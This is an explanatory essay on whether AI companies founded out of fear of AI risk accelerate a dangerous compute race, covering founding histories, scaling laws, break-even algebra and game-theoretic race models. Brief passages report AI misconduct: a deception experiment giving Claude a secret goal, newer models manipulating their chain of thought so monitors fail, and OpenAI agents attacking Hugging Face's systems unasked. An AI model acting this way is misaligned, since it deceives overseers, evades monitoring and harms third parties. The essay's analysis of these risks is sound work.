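# Whether AI companies' safety-motivated race for compute can itself produce the harms they fear

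## What the claim says, and which companies it concerns

People who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill or disempower humanity founded several of the companies that now lead in building it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. Critics argue that these founders have helped bring about the danger they feared. On this view, each new company added a competitor and had to raise money for huge amounts of computing power, which sped up a race that leaves less time to make AI safe. Defenders reply that others would have built the technology anyway, and that the world is better off with careful people among the leaders.

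Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. With AI, the best-known route is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its makers specified badly and nobody can correct it or switch it off. In misuse, the system obeys, but the person giving the orders wants to hurt people on a large scale. An AI that works as its makers intend could also give one company, government or person lasting power over everyone else. In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. He named misspecified goals, malicious people subverting a deployed system, and an economy that grows out of control without improving human lives.

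People who mostly fear power in few hands have a reason to want more companies building AI, while those who mostly fear loss of control have a reason to want fewer, since each additional competitor makes it harder for any company to stop and check its work. In much of the companies' early history, people acted on one of these fears and, according to their critics, increased the danger behind the other.

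In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had drafted it. It didn't specify who should reduce the risk or whether anyone should stop building AI, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting it.

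### Why everything comes back to compute

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models yet built, and a frontier company is one that trains such models. Training takes compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them.

A company can use its compute to train new models and run the experiments that lead to better ones, to run finished models for customers, or to do safety research. In July 2023, Vox described a safety experiment planned by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. He would give a version of the company's model, Claude, a secret goal (to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible) and then see whether standard training methods removed the deception. An experiment like that needs a capable model and chips to run it on, and those chips cannot serve customers at the same time.

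Compute did not always seem this important. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that top people produce the powerful ideas and that massive clusters of chips "play a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Both emails appear in a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk. In the meantime, engineers had learned to use hundreds of chips together on a single experiment. Sutskever explained that before this, a big cluster let Google run more experiments than a university but not larger ones, so a university could keep up. Afterwards, the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for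 AGI.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI quantified the relationship. They found that a language model's loss, roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. If *L* is the loss and *C* the compute, and the size of the model is chosen well, then *L* is proportional to *C* to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, and modest falls in loss came with large gains in what the models could do. Better algorithms matter too, and the curve can't be used to predict which ability will appear at which loss. But it gave companies a reason to expect that a bigger cluster would produce a better model, and it is much easier to raise money for that than for the hope of a good idea. Four of the researchers, including Amodei, went on to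 co-found Anthropic.

### How the companies began

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg, its chief scientist, told TIME that he often talked openly about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might pose, to see how people reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers". In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also worried that large companies or governments might panic in secret and set off an arms race.

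According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project. The plan needed more money than DeepMind could comfortably raise. In 2014 Hassabis sold the company to Google, turning down a higher offer from Facebook and a bid from Musk, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute.

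OpenAI's story starts with that sale. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Like Hassabis, he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that AI in the hands of many individuals seemed the safest future. Altman had chosen this model for the same reason as Hassabis, but a second project meant that the two would compete.

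Musk's motives were partly personal. In 2026 he testified that OpenAI's founding stemmed from a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis felt double-crossed because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a DeepMind safety meeting, listened to the company's plans, and then backed a rival.

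The public announcement was much milder than the emails. OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit free of any need to make money for investors, promised to encourage researchers to publish, and gave the danger half a sentence: it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Extinction does not come up. Of the two, the emails are the better evidence of motive. Altman wrote the early ones before there was a company to defend, whereas Musk remarked of the announcement that its whole point was to attract top talent. (The caveat is that the emails became public through a lawsuit, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish in its own defence.)

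They also show how early the competition began. Brockman's team had planned to announce $100 million in funding, but Musk insisted on $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's entire staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The critics' case is about as old as OpenAI. Three weeks after the launch, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research "may increase the risk to the world".

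The founders soon came to distrust one another as well. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that for the same reason they did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk left the board in February 2018.

In 2021 a group of OpenAI's researchers and managers also left and founded Anthropic. They told Vox that they wanted to build a safety-first company. They argued that they needed to build models, not merely study them, because outsiders could not do the safety research. Kaplan, by then an Anthropic co-founder, said this research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to experiment on frontier models.

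Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He said he wanted an AI that seeks the truth and tries to understand the universe, and argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them interesting. In his later lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, the judge told the lawyers that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same ..." (ABC News, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*, 2026).

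Sutskever joined the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The next June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said their business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

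The founders' stated motives are open to question. The trial ended in May 2026 when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI governance, doubted the motives of all parties. "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" he asked in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). "It's power." The founders still talk about the danger. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed, though Outlook India noted that their companies went on developing more capable systems.

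The critics' argument depends little on whether a founder's fear is sincere, because a founder who only pretends to be afraid buys the same chips and provokes the same rivals. Sincerity does matter for predicting whether a company would hold back if its own tests came out badly.

### The chain, link by link

The argument is that companies that enter AI development because they fear its harms need money for compute, so they have to sell products, and that those products provoke competition from rivals, which leaves less time for safety.

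OpenAI fits this best. It says its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for compute. That August its software beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2, and Altman testified that Musk then pressed for far more capital. In a 2018 email quoted in O'Brien's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a capped return, and Microsoft put in billions, much of which went into giant data centres. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the court a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a few months later Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime".

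OpenAI's founders knew that a race could be dangerous. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and added that the founders were not willing to destroy the world in a close race. The same evening, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that investors might push a for-profit OpenAI in the wrong directions.

Some other companies fit the claim less neatly, and they show which steps in the argument can fail. DeepMind did not need its own products to pay for its early work. Karpathy put its 2016 operating expenses, excluding compute, at around $250 million, compared with about $20 billion in profit at Google's parent company. Safe Superintelligence planned to raise money without selling anything until it had built superintelligence. Anthropic looks more like OpenAI. By July 2023 it had raised $1.45 billion, about $400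 million of it from Google, and in a leaked pitch to investors it sought up to $5 billion more for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

The last link is less secure than it looks because it depends on what safety research needs. If it mostly needs calendar time, a faster race directly reduces the time available. If Kaplan is right that it mostly needs frontier models to experiment on, a faster race also makes the useful experiments possible sooner. In that case, the harm depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as everything else does.

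### A weak claim and a strong one

People who argue about this often switch between two claims. The weak claim is that these companies add some risk, which is hard to deny, since any company that trains frontier models might lose control of one or might speed up a rival by a few weeks. The strong claim is that these companies leave the world in more danger than if they had stayed out of the race.

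Let *a* be the risk that a company adds by speeding up the race, and *b* the risk that it removes by being safer than whoever would have taken its place and by improving its rivals' behaviour. The weak version requires only that *a* is greater than zero. The strong version requires that *a* is greater than *b*, and the break-even condition is *a* = *b*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points through speed and lowers it by three through better practice. The weak version is then true of that company and the strong version false. Judging whether the strong version is true of Anthropic therefore takes more than a list of the ways it has sped things up, which covers only *a*, or a list of its safety research, which covers only part of *b*.

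Both quantities depend on what would have happened without the company, which differs from case to case. Without OpenAI in 2015, Google would have had DeepMind and a long lead. Without Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI and Google would both still have been there, with Meta and several Chinese developers behind them. A late entrant can therefore say, often truthfully, that the race was already on and that it added little to the speed. But every entrant after the first can say the same. Each company could pass the test when judged individually, with the others taken as given, even if all of them together fail it.

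## Why a company that fears AI decides to build it

People who build AI because they fear it have reasoned in much the same way since Altman's 2015 email to Musk. They believe that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, and that how dangerous it is depends on who does. They also believe that safety researchers need frontier models to experiment on, and that a company needs to be at the frontier to influence other companies and governments. Staying there takes a great deal of compute, so anyone who accepts these premises and is frightened enough would conclude that they should raise money for chips.

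Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. In his view, a careful company could bring the total risk from AI below what it would be without that company, partly by making its own models safer and partly through a race to the top, in which its example pushes rivals toward better practices. This contradicts the critics' strong claim. Amodei writes that a race to the top works better from the lead, but he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension, and still thinks Anthropic's record over six years supports the strategy.

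### Whether someone else would build it

Defenders give two reasons for not stopping, which are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) called stopping AI forever neither possible nor desirable. Amodei likewise calls a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. If the benefits of AI are worth the danger, a company can justify building it even without rivals; otherwise, the whole case depends on rivals.

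Joe Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is that otherwise somebody else will. He studied AI risk for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, before taking a job at Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he does not believe that medical and economic benefits currently justify a risk of that size. He thinks even a selfish person alive today would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later.

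The claim that AI will be built anyway leaves out when it will be built. Altman asked Musk whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI at all, and OpenAI wrote about stopping it forever. Critics can agree that AI is inevitable and still object, because a company that brings powerful AI forward by two years leaves the world two fewer years to prepare.

The premise has also become truer as people acted on it, because each new company gave the next founders another rival to worry about. On *evhub's shortform*, a LessWrong page where the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger invited criticism of his employer, one commenter observed that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all worried that other people would reach AGI first and impose their values on the world.

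DeepMind's founders could not have relied on this premise in the same way, because so many people dismissed AGI in 2010 that they could hardly claim a competitor was about to build it. Hassabis's plan for a single team was meant to prevent a race, and it worked only until OpenAI launched about five years later.

### How much the builder matters

If somebody is going to build advanced AI, how much safer a careful developer makes the world depends on how hard the technology is to make safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible futures by that difficulty. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said the stakes of its actions would then be much lower. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In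 the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, and a careful company's superintelligence would be about as deadly as a careless one's. Anthropic's job would then be to prove the danger and raise the alarm.

A careful builder therefore makes a big difference only in the intermediate futures. In the pessimistic ones, its value comes from persuading everyone, itself included, to stop. Anthropic added that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so a company could watch its tests go well for years and learn too late which world it was in. For this reason, Anthropic said in 2023 that it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic world unless it had enough evidence to rule that out.

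The careful company's advantage is also limited if Carlsmith is right that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks the best available plan comes down to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the safety problem for us. A careful company might still do better at this than a careless one, since it would look harder for trouble and might notice it sooner, but that is a smaller advantage than knowing how to make superintelligence safe.

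### Experiments on the newest models

Anthropic's founders said from the start that safety researchers need frontier models, and in 2023 they gave four reasons. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. Finally, if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it.

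OpenAI said much the same in 2023, reporting that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives two examples. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between answers. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and which became possible only once companies had built models that reason this way. Both are good evidence that theory and small models were not enough. However, Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less as models advance, partly because newer models can manipulate their own reasoning and do more without writing it out.

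In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says today's models offer an almost endless supply of insight, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If he's right, the need to study frontier models, once a reason to hurry, is now a reason to slow down, because researchers already have more to study than they have time for.

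Safety researchers also need access to a frontier model more than they need to train one. Amodei himself wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. People with that access could do a good deal of safety research without founding another competitor. Defenders can answer that some company has to be willing to grant it, and that Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for the others. They can add, as Anthropic did in 2023, that somebody must also build the research into real products quickly. But a commenter on evhub's page guessed that the chance that alignment researchers (who work on making AI do what people intend) really need Anthropic to speed up the arms race is below 50%. The commenter argues more convincingly that a company that does something it admits is harmful, for the sake of research, should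 be very sure that the research requires it.

This premise also doesn't require anyone to sell anything. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. It began releasing Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Researchers could have continued that way indefinitely if somebody had kept paying for the chips.

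### The price of a place at the frontier

OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But the charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

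Amodei concedes in a footnote that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so the premise supports being near the front more than being first. Carlsmith lists what companies near the front are unusually well placed to do, including setting norms for testing, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour in their models, supporting regulation and panicking credibly at the right moment. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does these things at crippling cost to its business. People outside the companies have some influence too. The Center for AI Safety drafted the 2023 extinction statement without training a model of its own, though much of the statement's influence came from its signatories.

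OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the billions it had decided it needed. Pachocki writes that around 2017 the company sought much more compute than it had planned to use, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence how AGI affects the world.

He uses almost the same words about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. He says OpenAI focuses its research on it because that is the only way to stay at the frontier. But in the next paragraph he says he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective action, and elsewhere in the essay he calls for extreme caution. A founder who decides that the company must be at the frontier doesn't know what that will involve. In 2017 it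 involved bigger clusters, and in 2026 it involves recursive self-improvement, the step that OpenAI's chief scientist most wants the industry to take slowly.

### A break-even condition

Even if all five premises are true, entry might do more harm than good, because none of them specifies the size of any effect. Some algebra can illustrate which sizes matter, though nobody has measured the quantities in it.

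Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if the company stays out, and *q* its chance of building powerful AI first if it enters. From here on, *b* is only how much safer the world is if this company builds it first instead of a rival, and *s* is how much the company's example improves the rivals. As before, *a* is the risk the company adds through speed.

If the company enters and gets there first, the risk is *r* − *b* + *a*. If it enters and a rival gets there first, the risk is *r* − *s* + *a*. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

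risk with entry = *r* − *qb* + *a* − (1 − *q*)*s*

Entry lowers the risk only if this is less than *r*, which means

*a* < *qb* + (1 − *q*)*s*

A hypothetical from an online forum discussion about Anthropic puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does, so *r* is 30% and *b* is 15 points. These figures were for the sake of argument and not anyone's forecast. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first and no effect on rivals, it can add up to 5 points of risk through speed and still do good, not the full 15. If it also makes its rivals 3 points safer, the limit rises to 7 points.

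| Advantage over rivals (*b*) | Chance of being first (*q*) | Improvement in rivals (*s*) | Most risk that speed can add (*a*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points | 1/3 | 0 | 5 points |
| 15 points | 1/3 | 3 points | 7 points |
| 15 points | 1/2 | 3 points | 9 points |
| 5 points | 1/3 | 0 | 1.7 points |
| 0 | 1/3 | 3 points | 2 points |

The condition doesn't depend on the total risk *r*, except that *r* caps *b*, since a company can't remove more risk than there is. So two people can agree that AI is terribly dangerous and disagree completely about whether Anthropic should exist. The last row describes a company that is no safer than anyone else but still does some good, entirely by improving its rivals.

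The third row shows how a case for entering turns into a case for racing. Whenever *b* is larger than *s*, the company raises its limit by raising its chance of being first. With *b* at 15 and *s* at 3, every ten percentage points added to *q* raise the limit by 1.2 points of risk. A sincere founder who believes those numbers has a reason to buy more chips and move faster, until the extra speed adds more to *a* than to the limit. Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. That position is sensible if most of the benefit comes through *s*, but harder to hold for someone who thinks most of it comes through *b*.

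The model overstates the benefit of entering early because it assumes the race ends once somebody wins. If a less careful rival finishes six months later, the first company has gained only six months, and the value of that lead depends on how the company uses it. Pachocki calls defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He says people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue AI agents, but adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

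*r* is also easy to misjudge. Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic, but warns that anyone imagining this should also consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably be making OpenAI or Google more careful, in which case the risk without Anthropic is lower than it looks, and so is the benefit of having Anthropic.

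### Who judges which company is safer

The company estimates all these quantities when it decides to enter, and it wants a particular answer. In 2023 Anthropic's leaders acknowledged that their own work on AI might have biased their expectation of rapid progress. But Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his published notes on the company's statement of its core views, found the statement unpersuasive because it barely discussed incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a lengthy defence. Anthropic had acknowledged the trade-off between research and acceleration but had not explained why its own people could be trusted to balance the two.

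In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping and promises to act superbly once climate change becomes a crisis. He worried that even an honest company might let its profits bias it toward waiting for final, apocalyptic proof that never arrives.

Money is the obvious source of bias, but it may not be the largest. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and admitted that some risk remained. In the comments under his post, an Anthropic employee who holds shares wrote that the money hardly ever came to mind when arguing internally for things that would cost the company. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee thought that social and professional surroundings distort judgement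 far more than shares do. That seems plausible, and it would be harder for Anthropic to fix, because a company can change how it pays people much more easily than whom they talk to all day. People who doubt that Anthropic is the safer builder are also less likely to join it and more likely to leave, so its staff's agreement on the point is weak evidence.

An outsider can look at conduct instead. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, contends that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later released models that did. The post concludes that employees should treat Anthropic more like a normal frontier company. Carlsmith is more charitable. He finds some evidence that investors got that impression, but he also thinks Anthropic took costly steps to hold back, which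 suggests that its reluctance was real even though it did not last. On either reading, an estimate of *b* based on what the founders intended in 2021 would have been too high.

The wrong companies can enter even if nobody is biased. Suppose ten groups each make an honest but imprecise estimate of how much more safely they would build AI than everyone else. The groups that most overestimate their advantage are the most likely to start a company, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

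Suppose three groups each believe that they are 15 points safer than the rest, that they have a one-in-five chance of being first, and that they add 2 points of risk through speed. Each expects to lower the risk by 3 points through its chance of being first and raise it by 2 through speed, a net reduction of one point, so all three sincerely conclude that the world needs one more careful company and go ahead. If they are in fact no safer than anybody else and have no effect on their rivals, the risk rises from 30% to 36%. (The numbers are again invented, and the sum assumes that the three contributions simply add up.)

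This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. One proposed solution is for each company to follow the policy it would want every company to follow, and stay out of the race. Carlsmith rejects this as an argument for Anthropic to shut down alone. The policy helps only if the other players reason in a similar way, and some have said, in effect, that they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices are not linked to Anthropic's. This is a fair reply about the reckless players, but it doesn't cover the careful ones, who do reason alike and could in principle have agreed to form one company instead of several.

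Other critics refuse to weigh the harm a company would do by building AI against the harm it might prevent. They argue that if several people mean to set fire to a house, none of them may light the match on the grounds that he would use less petrol. Defenders answer that an arsonist who refuses at least leaves his own fire unlit, whereas a company that refuses to build AI may leave everyone in as much danger as before. That brings the dispute back to whether the technology is coming anyway.

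### The insiders who disagree

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of his public statement. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Many people at OpenAI, he said, had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

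Coxon objected to Anthropic's reasoning but didn't accuse it of faking its safety work. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would eventually force people to cut corners. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and that a private company should not be the one to launch such a gamble. He thought a better path might exist. That summer OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to, and Coxon believed that such warnings had made agreements between American companies to slow down more achievable. Preventing a global race might take a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He thought his colleagues were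 too sure that somebody else would build the technology, and he told Axios that the mood inside the company sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on.

He is a fairly good witness on motive. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and his only shares from his time in the industry were in OpenAI. He is a weaker witness on Anthropic's internal culture because he had worked there for only four months.

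Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that he and his colleagues did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

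Hubinger's 10% estimate of how dangerous AI is got most of the attention, but he and Coxon did not disagree about the danger, so the estimate doesn't explain why one left and the other stayed. His remark about the missing plan matters more here, because it suggests that even Anthropic's advantage over its rivals so far consists mostly of effort. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone.

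Anthropic wrote in June that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that everyone might end up less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, called this reasoning circular and unfalsifiable, arguing that under it nothing could ever make Anthropic stop.

That is slightly overstated, because Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, though he believes it can. But this condition doesn't address the critics' strong claim. Even if safe AI is possible, Anthropic could still be making the world more dangerous if its speed adds more risk than its care removes. Carlsmith comes closer to the right test. He thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race unilaterally to do the right thing, turning to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely, and he wishes he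 were more confident that it would.

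## What models of AI races predict about money, chips and extra competitors

The break-even condition depends on *a*, the risk that a company adds through speed. Nobody can observe *a* directly, because history happened only once, so economists and game theorists have built simple mathematical models of races instead. In these models, a few players choose how fast and how carefully to develop AI, and the modeller works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone. Such a model can show when an extra competitor, or an extra billion dollars of chips, would make things worse, but it can't measure how dangerous the real race is.

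### Cutting corners to win

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely.

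As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises it, each team under these rules can rationally cut its own safety effort to win, even though the result is a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. Extra teams can raise the danger, particularly when winning depends more on risk-taking than on skill. A lone team has nobody to beat and can be as careful as it likes, but in a crowded field of similar teams, a small cut in safety effort can move a team from the middle to the front.

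The danger of a race depends heavily on how much each team minds losing. A team that values a rival's safe victory nearly as much as its own has little reason to take risks. OpenAI's founders, several of whom feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, valued a rival's safe victory far less than their own. People who expect a dictatorship if they lose will accept considerable risk to win, and in this model that makes the race more dangerous even if all of them sincerely want AI to be safe.

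Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the race was least dangerous when teams knew nobody's skill, more dangerous when they knew only their own, and most dangerous when they knew everyone's. A team that can see a rival just ahead knows how much care it must drop to overtake. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a later model in which public knowledge of everyone's capabilities lowers the risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners practically guarantees victory. They also cite a result that a leader who is far enough ahead has an incentive to share some technology with a trailing team that agrees to drop out. In its charter, OpenAI made a similar offer to drop out, under some conditions, if another project was ahead.

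### Cheaper chips

In the 2016 model, a team's skill is a matter of luck. Jensen and colleagues make the players buy it. Each player purchases compute and divides it between performance and safety. If *x* units go to performance and *y* units to safety, then

performance: *P* = *B* × *x*^β

safety: *S* = *A* × *y*^α ÷ *P*^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the player is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance grow with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets better. *S* is the odds that a player avoids causing a disaster, so *S* = 3 means a three-in-four chance of avoiding one. Each player's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner collects a fixed prize if nobody causes a disaster, everyone suffers if somebody does, and every player pays for its compute.

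With two identical players, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a player doubles the compute it spends on each purpose. If θ is 0.5, the odds of safety rise by about 19%, because the extra safety work more than makes up for the stronger system. If θ is 2, the odds fall by about 29%. The two effects cancel when θ is 1.

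So whether cheap chips are good or bad for safety depends on θ, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with compute according to a power law. They cite benchmarks on which it does, but admit that the evidence is much thinner than for performance. Those benchmarks tested whether language models from 2021 and 2022 were helpful and harmless, not whether people can control a superintelligence. Anthropic's optimistic scenarios correspond roughly to a low θ and its pessimistic ones to a high θ. Pachocki's report that chain-of-thought monitoring becomes less reliable as models advance is a small piece of evidence that θ is high.

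A government or an investor could also make compute cheap for only one player. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the other players can no longer compete and the favoured one can stop worrying about speed. This resembles Hassabis's original plan for a single team, except that someone has to pay for it. The result depends on the players caring only about who wins. If the favoured player also wants advanced AI soon for its own sake, a large subsidy no longer ensures safety. A modest subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, since it strengthens one competitor without forcing out the others.

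Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, mostly with two players, and checked that each result held. They did not prove the results in general. In the model, players can't enter or leave the race.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed, and the chance that AGI brings doom rises.

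The model has a critical number of companies. Below it, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the chance of doom. Above it, achieving AGI has negative expected value, and the companies race anyway. A simplified version shows the condition. Let *V* be what a company gains if its AGI turns out well, *L* what it loses in a catastrophe, and *p* the chance of catastrophe. AGI is worth achieving as long as

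(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*

Each new competitor raises *p*, the probability of catastrophe. The critical number of competitors is the number at which a company's expected loss from catastrophe equals its expected gain from success. For example, if a catastrophe is four times as bad for the company as success is good, the company should want AGI only while *p* is below 20%.

Companies would keep racing past that point because a catastrophe hits them whether or not they took part, Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. She said they therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

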